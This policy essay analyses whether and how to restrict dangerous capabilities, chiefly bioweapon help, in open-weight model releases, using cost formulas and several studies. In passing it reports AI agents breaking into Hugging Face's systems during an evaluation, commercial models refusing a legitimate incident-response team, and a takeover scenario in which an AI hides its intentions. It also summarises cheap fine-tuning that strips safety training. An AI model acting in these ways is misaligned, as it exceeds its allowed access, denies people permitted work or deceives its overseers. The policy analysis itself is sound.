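# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities in open releases: which capabilities, and how narrowly

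## What open release changes, and what an anti-proliferation limit is

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are closed. Their parameters stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers send requests to those servers.

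Few people object to most open-weight models. The argument is about a handful of abilities that some models partly have or may soon have: helping someone make a biological weapon, helping someone break into computer systems, and doing the research that produces better AI, with little human help. An anti-proliferation limit is a rule or policy meant to stop or delay the spread of such an ability to people who would misuse it. It might cover one ability or many, and it might apply to every model or only to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

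### Weights and the degrees of openness

A finished language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training gradually adjusts billions of these numbers. What the model learns, such as French grammar or organic chemistry, ends up spread across them, so nobody can open the file and find a separate section on chemistry.

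Training is also the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, though running a large model still takes powerful hardware, which a user can own or rent.

Closed models differ in how much access outsiders get. Some, such as Google's Flamingo, never leave the company. The public can use others through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own data. In all of these cases, the weights stay with the developer.

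Journalists often write "open source" when they mean open-weight. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that puts few conditions on its use. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence terms and only the code needed to run them. The distinction matters because supporters of open models often appeal to the good record of open-source software. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that record, and that openness had so far done AI more good than harm, but doubted that the same would hold for highly capable models. They argued that finding a safety flaw in a model takes a lot of time and computing power, that the fix is often not straightforward, and that nobody can ensure it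 reaches the copies already in use.

### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, so they can log it, screen it, ask who is sending it and close the account. In autumn 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A person who runs downloaded weights on their own computer has no account to ban, and the developer would probably never hear of any misuse. It is also hard to find out how far an open model has spread or what people do with it, which makes both the harms and the benefits difficult to measure (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open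 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Open release also takes away a developer's ability to withdraw a faulty update. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot roll back and that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer can publish a corrected model, but the correction works only if the people who build on the old one choose to adopt it. Anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a good reason to keep using the old model.

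Open release also changes whether a model can be recalled. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announces that the company must disable both models for all customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos went only to approved US institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

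Whether or not the order was wise, it worked almost at once, but a similar order could not have done the same to published weights. Hugging Face or GitHub can remove a model from its site, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Developers and governments must therefore make any checks before publication, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes from the same facts.

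### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Developers run filters and monitors on their own servers to check what goes into a model and what comes out. When someone else runs the model on their own computer, these safeguards work only if that person chooses to use them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but this training is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that store everything else it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

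Changing them is also far cheaper than training a model. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a finding that less than $200 was enough to remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models without harming its performance. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

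Closed models can also be abused. Users get past their refusals with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attackers still succeed at a high rate. But the developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak and fix the model for everyone, so the attacker has to start again, whereas a jailbreak that works on downloaded weights will keep working on them.

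A more promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant material from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues describe mixed results, with filtering sharply reducing what models knew about biological risks in some studies but an attempt on gpt-oss not working. They leave open whether filtering can help at all with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome. Even that would matter for policy, because the case for keeping a filtered model's weights private weakens as filtering works better against a given danger.

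### What openness provides

An open-weight model costs nothing to use beyond the computing power to run it. A small company or a university in a poor country cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but it can download one and adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never go to an outside company.

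An open release gives researchers access that a closed model's API does not, so they can study the model's internal workings, alter it and repeat each other's experiments. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. NTIA also notes that outside auditors can use the weights to verify a developer's safety checks.

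Competition is the benefit that is clearest in the figures. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Between January and June 2026, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in its traffic fell from 55 to 33 per cent, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, and DeepSeek's open models took a clear lead. OpenRouter's customers are probably keener than most to switch models, so the fall may overstate the change in the wider market. Price was one reason for the fall. The June order was another, because a business that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry that a government will switch it off. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that in December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight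 models, citing lower costs among other arguments.

Some of this is common ground. Anthropic sells closed models and stands to gain from weaker open competitors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in a statement the company published in July 2026. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on them. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes the claim, made in an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) and others signed, that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

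### Nonproliferation, applied to AI

The word nonproliferation comes from arms control, where it means preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made a detailed case for applying the idea to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

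Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. This part of their strategy isn't aimed at China, because they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain a great power. They consider terrorists less predictable, so they think states can't rely on deterrence alone and must also limit what terrorists are able to do. They call security against a rival superpower's spies implausible, since it could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. In their view, publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival state stealing it, because a release also gives terrorists the model.

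Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal has three pillars. One is compute security, which means knowing where the advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need licences that identify each chip and its recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would visit data centres. A chip could also check its own location and shut down in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to enriched uranium, which is also physical and hard to make.

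Information security protects the weights and research ideas inside AI companies from hackers and from employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. For open release, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as a model with the skill of an expert virologist. They also describe hacking skill as a danger, but the red line they draw for weights concerns virology.

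The remaining pillar, which they call AI security, consists of safeguards on the models that companies offer to the public: refusal training, filters and identity checks. A restricted capability would be available to a verified virologist with a legitimate project but not to a new anonymous account. They would add compulsory government tests of these safeguards, and they float the idea of presuming a developer partly responsible if its model helps someone cause grave harm.

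Nearly all of that last pillar depends on the model staying on a server. Once the weights are public, only chip controls remain, and they are less effective for this purpose than the uranium comparison suggests, because running a finished frontier model takes far fewer chips than the enormous number needed to train it. For open models, preventing proliferation therefore depends mostly on the decision whether to publish. The policy researcher Helen Toner considers nonproliferation the wrong approach to AI misuse altogether, since capabilities become cheaper to reproduce every year.

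### Four things a limit may restrict

People who argue about "restricting open models" often have different acts in mind. A limit can apply to training a model, publishing its weights, offering access to it, or using it for harm.

A limit on training keeps a developer from creating the capability at all. Amodei supports controls on chip sales to China for this reason. He considers it irrelevant whether Chinese models are open, because the most dangerous model may be one that only an army sees. But such a limit is broad. The chips that could train a virology model could also train a translation model, and an exporter cannot block one use without blocking the other.

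A limit on publication is less restrictive than a ban on building the model. The developer may still build the model and sell access to it, and vaccine researchers may still use it through a server. But the researchers lose the local copy, along with its privacy, its low price and the freedom to inspect its internals.

The June 2026 order limited access, as did the arrangement that followed it, in which OpenAI let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Unlike publication limits, access limits can allow some people to use a model and not others. But they require someone to control who uses it, and nobody does once the model has been downloaded.

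A limit on use punishes anyone who builds a weapon or breaks into a network, whatever tools they had. Much of this law already exists, and NTIA listed the prohibitions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the factors that determine how much danger open models add. Such a limit takes nothing away from lawful users, but it mostly takes effect after someone has begun to break the law, and it deters only people who fear the penalty.

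These distinctions help explain why the US government's restrictions in the summer of 2026 fell on closed models. On 4 August White House officials told leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not go through its new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If irreversibility were the only consideration, we would expect open models to face the tighter restrictions. A plausible explanation is that a government can cut off access to a closed model with a letter to a single company. Dawn reported that the interventions made open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive.

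Anyone who would limit publication has to decide which capabilities to restrict and how far the limit should reach. A capability cannot qualify merely because it relates to something dangerous, since textbooks already explain how viruses spread. Much depends on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could do without it. If a capability does qualify, the limit could cover the whole model or only part of its knowledge, and it could apply to every developer or only those at the frontier. It could also be permanent or last only until defences have caught up.

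## How to decide whether a capability justifies restriction

A capability justifies restriction if withholding it prevents more harm than it causes. Six questions help decide this. How bad is the worst realistic harm? How much does the model raise an attacker's chance of causing it? Could the attacker get equally good help elsewhere? Do defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do? Can anyone undo the harm? What lawful uses would people lose? How serious a capability looks can vary from one question to the next.

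### The six questions

The worst harm a capability could cause matters separately from the harm it typically causes. A typical computer intrusion costs a company some money, and a typical attempt at bioterrorism fails. But a new pandemic could kill millions of people, and even a small chance of that can outweigh many ordinary crimes.

Uplift is the amount by which a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. It depends heavily on who is using the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack the skill to do the physical work. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. A state programme probably gains less in relative terms, because it already employs experts,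 though a modest improvement to a large programme may matter more in absolute terms. If a model's weights are open, a skilled team can also remove its safeguards and publish the result for people with no skill at all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore assesses a release by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it.

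The question about substitutes is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models in August 2025, before it published the weights. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Someone who had already downloaded DeepSeek's model would therefore have gained little on that test, although OpenAI accepted that its release could add new capabilities in this area.

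Whether a capability justifies restriction can depend on society's defenses as well as on the model. Concordia AI and Z.AI treat a release as unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. By that reasoning, a model that helps people design viruses is less dangerous where companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders than where they don't.

Reversibility matters for both the harm and the decision to release. A bank can refund stolen money, but deaths are permanent. Similarly, a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall one it has published. This favours waiting when the evidence is poor, but it can't justify waiting forever, because the evidence is always somewhat poor.

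NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions could slow research, including research on safety and bias, and push investment and talent into more permissive countries. NTIA expects targeted restrictions on certain classes of models to do less harm than broad ones. It also notes that if other capable countries don't restrict their models, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

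### A formula for the value of a delay

A simple formula combines most of these questions for a restriction that delays an open release:

value of a delay = s · a · (p1 − p0) · H · d − (B · d + C)

- s is the share of attackers who have no substitute for the model.
- a is the number of attempts that attackers make each year.
- p0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and p1 is the chance with it.
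- H is the harm that one successful attack does.
- d is the length of the delay in years.
- B is the benefit that lawful users lose for each year of delay.
- C is the fixed cost of the restriction, such as the cost of setting it up.

The formula subtracts the cost of a restriction from the harm it averts. Both must be in the same unit, so if harm is measured in deaths and cost in dollars, we have to either put a monetary value on a life or express the lost benefits as lives. People will disagree about the conversion rate.

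All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 2 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.3% chance with it, and a successful attack kills 1,000,000 people. If every attacker had the model, it would cause an average of 2 × 0.002 × 1,000,000, or 4,000, extra deaths a year. Half of the attackers have no substitute for the model, so withholding it prevents an average of 2,000 deaths a year, and delaying its release by six months prevents 1,000.

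These are expected deaths, an average over everything that might happen. The delay in this example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, and otherwise makes no difference to the number of deaths.

We still have to subtract the costs from the benefit. If we value a life at $5 million, 1,000 lives are worth $5 billion. With no fixed cost, the delay is worthwhile as long as lawful users would lose less than $10 billion a year without the weights.

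If anyone can already download an equally capable model, every attacker has a substitute, so s is zero. The delay then averts no deaths but still has all its drawbacks. A weaker substitute reduces the benefit of delay but doesn't eliminate it. If attackers can already download a model that gives them a 0.25% chance of success, the new model adds 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2, and the delay averts 250 deaths instead of 1,000.

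The same arithmetic shows a weakness in judging models by marginal risk. Suppose developers publish ten models in a row, each of which raises the success rate by 0.02 percentage points. Delaying any one of them by six months would avert just 100 expected deaths, and a regulator who compared each model with the one before might approve all ten. Together they would triple the success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound, and Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Such a review would reveal the problem, but blocking the tenth model would still do little good because attackers would have the other nine. A regulator who wants to limit the total increase therefore has to act early in the series, when each step looks harmless.

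The hardest numbers to find are p0 and p1. An attacker has to get through several stages, so a model's score on a biology exam isn't a success rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the chance for the whole attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of then producing the weapon and a 50% chance of then releasing it effectively. The chance for the whole attack is 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 30% triples the total to 0.3%. But even a model that guaranteed a perfect plan could only raise it to 1%, because 98% of attackers would still fail at the laboratory work. A model that helped with the laboratory work could raise the total further, but evaluators can't distinguish between these two kinds of model with tests of written knowledge.

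GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert judgement and forecasting to estimate risk from test results. Such estimates are rough, but they make people who disagree about a release say which number they dispute.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers make the same number of attempts with or without the model, but capable AI may encourage people who would not otherwise try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures this as a separate kind of uplift, and its models of cyberattacks generally point to more attempts, because AI makes each attack easier to launch and draws in new attackers. If the model in the example doubled the number of attempts as well as tripling their success rate, it would cause 10,000 extra deaths a year instead of 4,000.

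The formula also errs in the other direction, overstating the benefit of a delay. It treats every attack the delay prevents as permanently prevented, but some attackers would wait six months and try again with the published model.

Whether delaying a model's release helps depends on the defences people build during the delay. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post, proposes a period of "responsible disclosure" if open models look likely to catch up with closed ones. Defenders would get to use a model, perhaps through an API, before its weights were released. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to fix it before publishing.

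Time alone doesn't produce the fixes, however. Anthropic gave some defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws in software. By late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them (about 6%), according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Many of the disclosures were probably recent, and most of the flaws weren't working routes of attack. But the maintainers were short of time to check and repair the software. A delay would achieve much more if they also received money and staff.

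### Who a restriction delays

A restriction may also delay the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this possibility mathematically. In it, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model, one with both lawful and harmful uses, and an imaginary planner chooses whatever is best for society. The planner can keep the model on a server permanently, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with hardly any.

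Three groups respond to the choice of whether to release a model publicly. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. They might steal the model, train their own or use a foreign release. Ordinary defenders also look for substitutes, but with less money and fewer illegal options. Opportunists mostly don't look for substitutes but misuse whatever is easy to get, so public release increases their number. The planner also counts the general benefits of openness, and a one-off loss from publishing a model that nobody can withdraw.

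Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays the same from month to month until it finds one. In his baseline case, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43 years. A restriction therefore gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders, as it does whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

In the baseline, about 61% of adversaries would have a substitute after a year of restriction, so releasing the model at the start would have helped only the other 39%. About half of defenders would still have no substitute, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both groups. But opportunists would have had almost no substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of the model, and their gain can outweigh everything else. Commey stresses that a defender advantage doesn't by itself make release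 the better policy.

Early access likewise gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At the baseline speeds, a six-month window gives a selected defender about a 60% chance of doing so. If defenders instead take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window gives a defender an 11% chance, and lengthening it barely helps.

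In the baseline case, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control does clearly worse, and release with minimal safeguards does worst. Safeguards that a skilled user can remove are still worth having in this model because they discourage opportunists.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimal safeguards in 6.8%. The inputs that most affected the case for permanent control were these:

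| Input | Permanent control is best when the input is in its lowest quarter | Permanent control is best when the input is in its highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% of combinations | 38.2% |
| General benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Losses from failure or abuse of the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

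Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms, without data to estimate them from, so none of these percentages is the probability that a policy is right. The results also change a lot with the ranges. Permanent control wins in 7.7% of cases when he narrows them and in 32.3% when he widens them. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and the harm done by people who could attack only after a public release.

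The model's most doubtful assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently of the others. Groups often get a substitute because another company publishes one. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, restriction gives adversaries less of a head start than the model implies, which weakens the case for releasing a capability to help defenders catch up. The case against pointless restrictions still holds, because after such a release attackers of every kind have the substitute.

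One incident suggests that control can shut defenders out. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's response team tried to use commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran itself. Nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could have lifted them. Even so, B, the benefit lost in the simpler formula, should include lost protection as well as lost convenience and profit.

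Under the model, one rule may not suit every danger. Restriction looks better when the main worry is amateurs who have no other source of help than when it is capable adversaries facing thousands of poorly equipped defenders.

### An estimate of deaths from open release

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model had open weights and closed models had good safeguards against this kind of misuse.

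Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt estimates killed about 30 million people. He thought such open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate requires either an increase of about 0.3% or some chance of much worse pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain. It depends on how many moderately competent people want to commit bioterrorism, and on whether one famous attack would inspire others, as mass shootings have.

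A reader objected that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low. The objection still matters because the calculation multiplies everything else by the number of attempts.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that in ordinary economic terms, open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models only through servers. Greenblatt doubts they do. If nothing else were at stake, he would consider these releases harmful.

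Greenblatt thinks much more is at stake than bioterrorism. He puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which powerful AI systems escape human control, at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights give outside researchers access that may help them find ways to control later systems, and open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism.

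This conclusion depends heavily on Greenblatt's view of takeover. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open releases would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by less than one part in 10,000. But an increase of the same size would double the damage, and Greenblatt admits that open models could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. The answer therefore depends on whether open releases raise or lower the toll, and the effect is far too small for anyone to measure. He also acknowledges that someone who expects governments and companies to handle powerful AI sensibly would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of bioterrorism.

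The research benefit may also come mainly from models that aren't very dangerous. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could withhold the largest models and keep publishing small ones without losing much of the benefit Greenblatt cares about. Giving outside researchers better access to closed models would also weaken his case for openness.

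Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them either. He would probably oppose releasing models that could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that could speed up research into new bioweapons, but thinks releasing them would probably be bad too.

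In the meantime, he wants less burdensome measures. Removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and serious screening of DNA orders could remove most of it at this level of capability. Both figures are guesses, but they matter for the decision because we should credit a restriction only with preventing deaths that would still occur with these measures in place.

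### Whether to wait for a smaller disaster

Greenblatt's advice is partly political, since fighting the supporters of open models would use up a lot of influence. Scott Alexander turned this concern into a general test in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By then, more than a hundred companies had signed the industry letter supporting open weights. Alexander thinks campaigners who took on this coalition before anything had gone wrong would use up all their influence and still lose.

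He also thinks governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after one happens. He cites the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. So he would push for action in advance only where waiting for the first "foreshock", a smaller disaster of the same kind, would be too late.

An AI takeover passes this test, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Alexander argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that countries can't wait until they need an international slowdown in AI development, because agreeing on one would take a long time. Hacking fails the test because, although criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

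Bioterrorism is the difficult case. Alexander observes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of trouble might be an anthrax letter that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic then and ban everything.

Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should alarm people.

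The counterargument looks stronger with numbers. If attempts happen at random, at an average of two a year as in the invented example, there is a 37% chance of none in a given six months. A failed attempt serves as a warning only if the police discover it and learn that AI helped, and a model running on the attacker's own computer sends no records to anyone.

Another problem, which he doesn't address, is that a ban after the first disaster can affect only later releases, because published models can't be recalled. Waiting for a small disaster is therefore safe only if the model used in it can't also be used to cause a large one. That seems plausible for hacking, where the damage tends to come in many separate incidents, but much less plausible for biology. A model that helps one person mail anthrax, which doesn't spread between people, might help another with a virus that does, and the first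 successful attack could be the large one. Users can also make a published model more capable with further training and better tools, so its worst use may come long after its release.

Governments may also not react as he predicts. After the Hugging Face attack, White House officials still left Chinese open models out of their new testing programme. This is an imperfect test of his prediction, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation and no open model was to blame. But it suggests that a shock from hacking may not lead to restrictions on open weights, let alone on biological capabilities.

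Alexander's test is most convincing as advice to campaigners about cyberattacks. It is less useful to developers, because a company can hold back its own weights for six months without first winning a political fight.

### Political persuasion as a contrast

Concordia AI and Z.AI also list large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the dangers that can block a release. Recent experiments show that AI is very good at persuasion, so persuasion is a useful test of whether the six questions affect the decision to restrict a capability.

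In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human experts in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

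The uplift is real, but the effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

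A temporary change of opinion could still decide a close election, which would be a serious harm. But a campaign would first have to get millions of voters into long conversations, and these participants were paid to take part. Voters may not welcome the attempt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States and Britain rated outreach by AI about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than outreach by humans, though they were no less willing to take part.

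The case for restricting persuasion is weakest when it comes to substitutes. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and instructed them to supply plenty of information. A campaign that couldn't download an open model could pay for one of these. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. Its persuasiveness seems to come mostly from producing many relevant claims very quickly, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove that ability without ruining the model for ordinary writing.

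Rival campaigns can use the same tools, and so can a small charity that can't afford fundraisers. Restricting open models might make the problem worse, because open weights are one of the few checks on the companies that control the most persuasive systems. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that these companies could decide which positions their systems will argue for.

The most troubling result is that participants were almost unable to tell when their partner made false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A dishonest campaign could exploit this, and with open weights no provider would be able to notice. But the same capability can be used honestly in vaccination drives, charity appeals and ordinary political argument. Withholding it would deny these uses to people who rely on open models, while a dishonest campaign could still use a closed one. Nobody has yet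 tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last. If they do, the harm would be more serious, but attackers would have just as many alternatives to open models.

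## Bioweapon guidance

Help with making biological weapons is the most widely accepted candidate for restriction. The worst realistic outcome is a pandemic, which would cause irreversible harm, and building a defence may take years. Hendrycks and colleagues set the skill of an expert virologist as the limit beyond which a model's weights should not be published. Greenblatt thinks open releases probably do more good than harm overall, yet he attributes around 100,000 expected deaths a year to this danger. Nearly all AI companies' published safety policies set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

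People who agree about how bad a pandemic would be may still disagree about whether today's models make one more likely. There is less evidence on the second question, and the best of it is about models that are more than a year old.

### Why defence is slow

An attacker with a contagious pathogen needs only one successful release, because the pathogen then spreads on its own. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, develop tests and vaccines, manufacture them and persuade people to take them. Western regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but much of the world waited far longer for doses.

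AI also helps defenders, since a model capable in virology can help design a vaccine. But a vaccine still has to be tested in clinical trials and manufactured, and an attacker skips both steps. A six-month delay in publishing a model therefore gives less protection in biology than in a field where defenders can send out a fix overnight. Slow defence strengthens the case for restriction, but it also means a short restriction achieves little unless governments use the time. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks them to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out.

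Two things partly offset the attacker's advantage. A contagious weapon is hard to aim and may kill the attacker's own side, which should put off most states and groups with political goals. The defenders who need the most dangerous knowledge are also fairly few, mainly virologists, vaccine developers and public health laboratories, and a company can check who they are. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, from March 2024, accepts that vaccine developers may need models with dangerous capabilities, but denies that this justifies giving everyone else unlimited access. Structured access suits biology better than a field where thousands of small organisations have to defend themselves, though it still disadvantages laboratories that can't send their data abroad or don't have the right paperwork.

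### From information to an attack

An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. A failure at any stage stops the attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

A language model can help most with planning, because that consists of finding, understanding and combining information. It can also explain how to look for materials, but it can't make a supplier sell them. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. A model can diagnose a failed experiment if the user describes it well. Production and release raise further practical problems, and mistakes at those stages can kill the attacker.

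Models already do very well on the parts of the work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, while virologists answering in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. The review also describes a 2026 experiment in which novices worked through eight sets of biological tasks on a computer. Those with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

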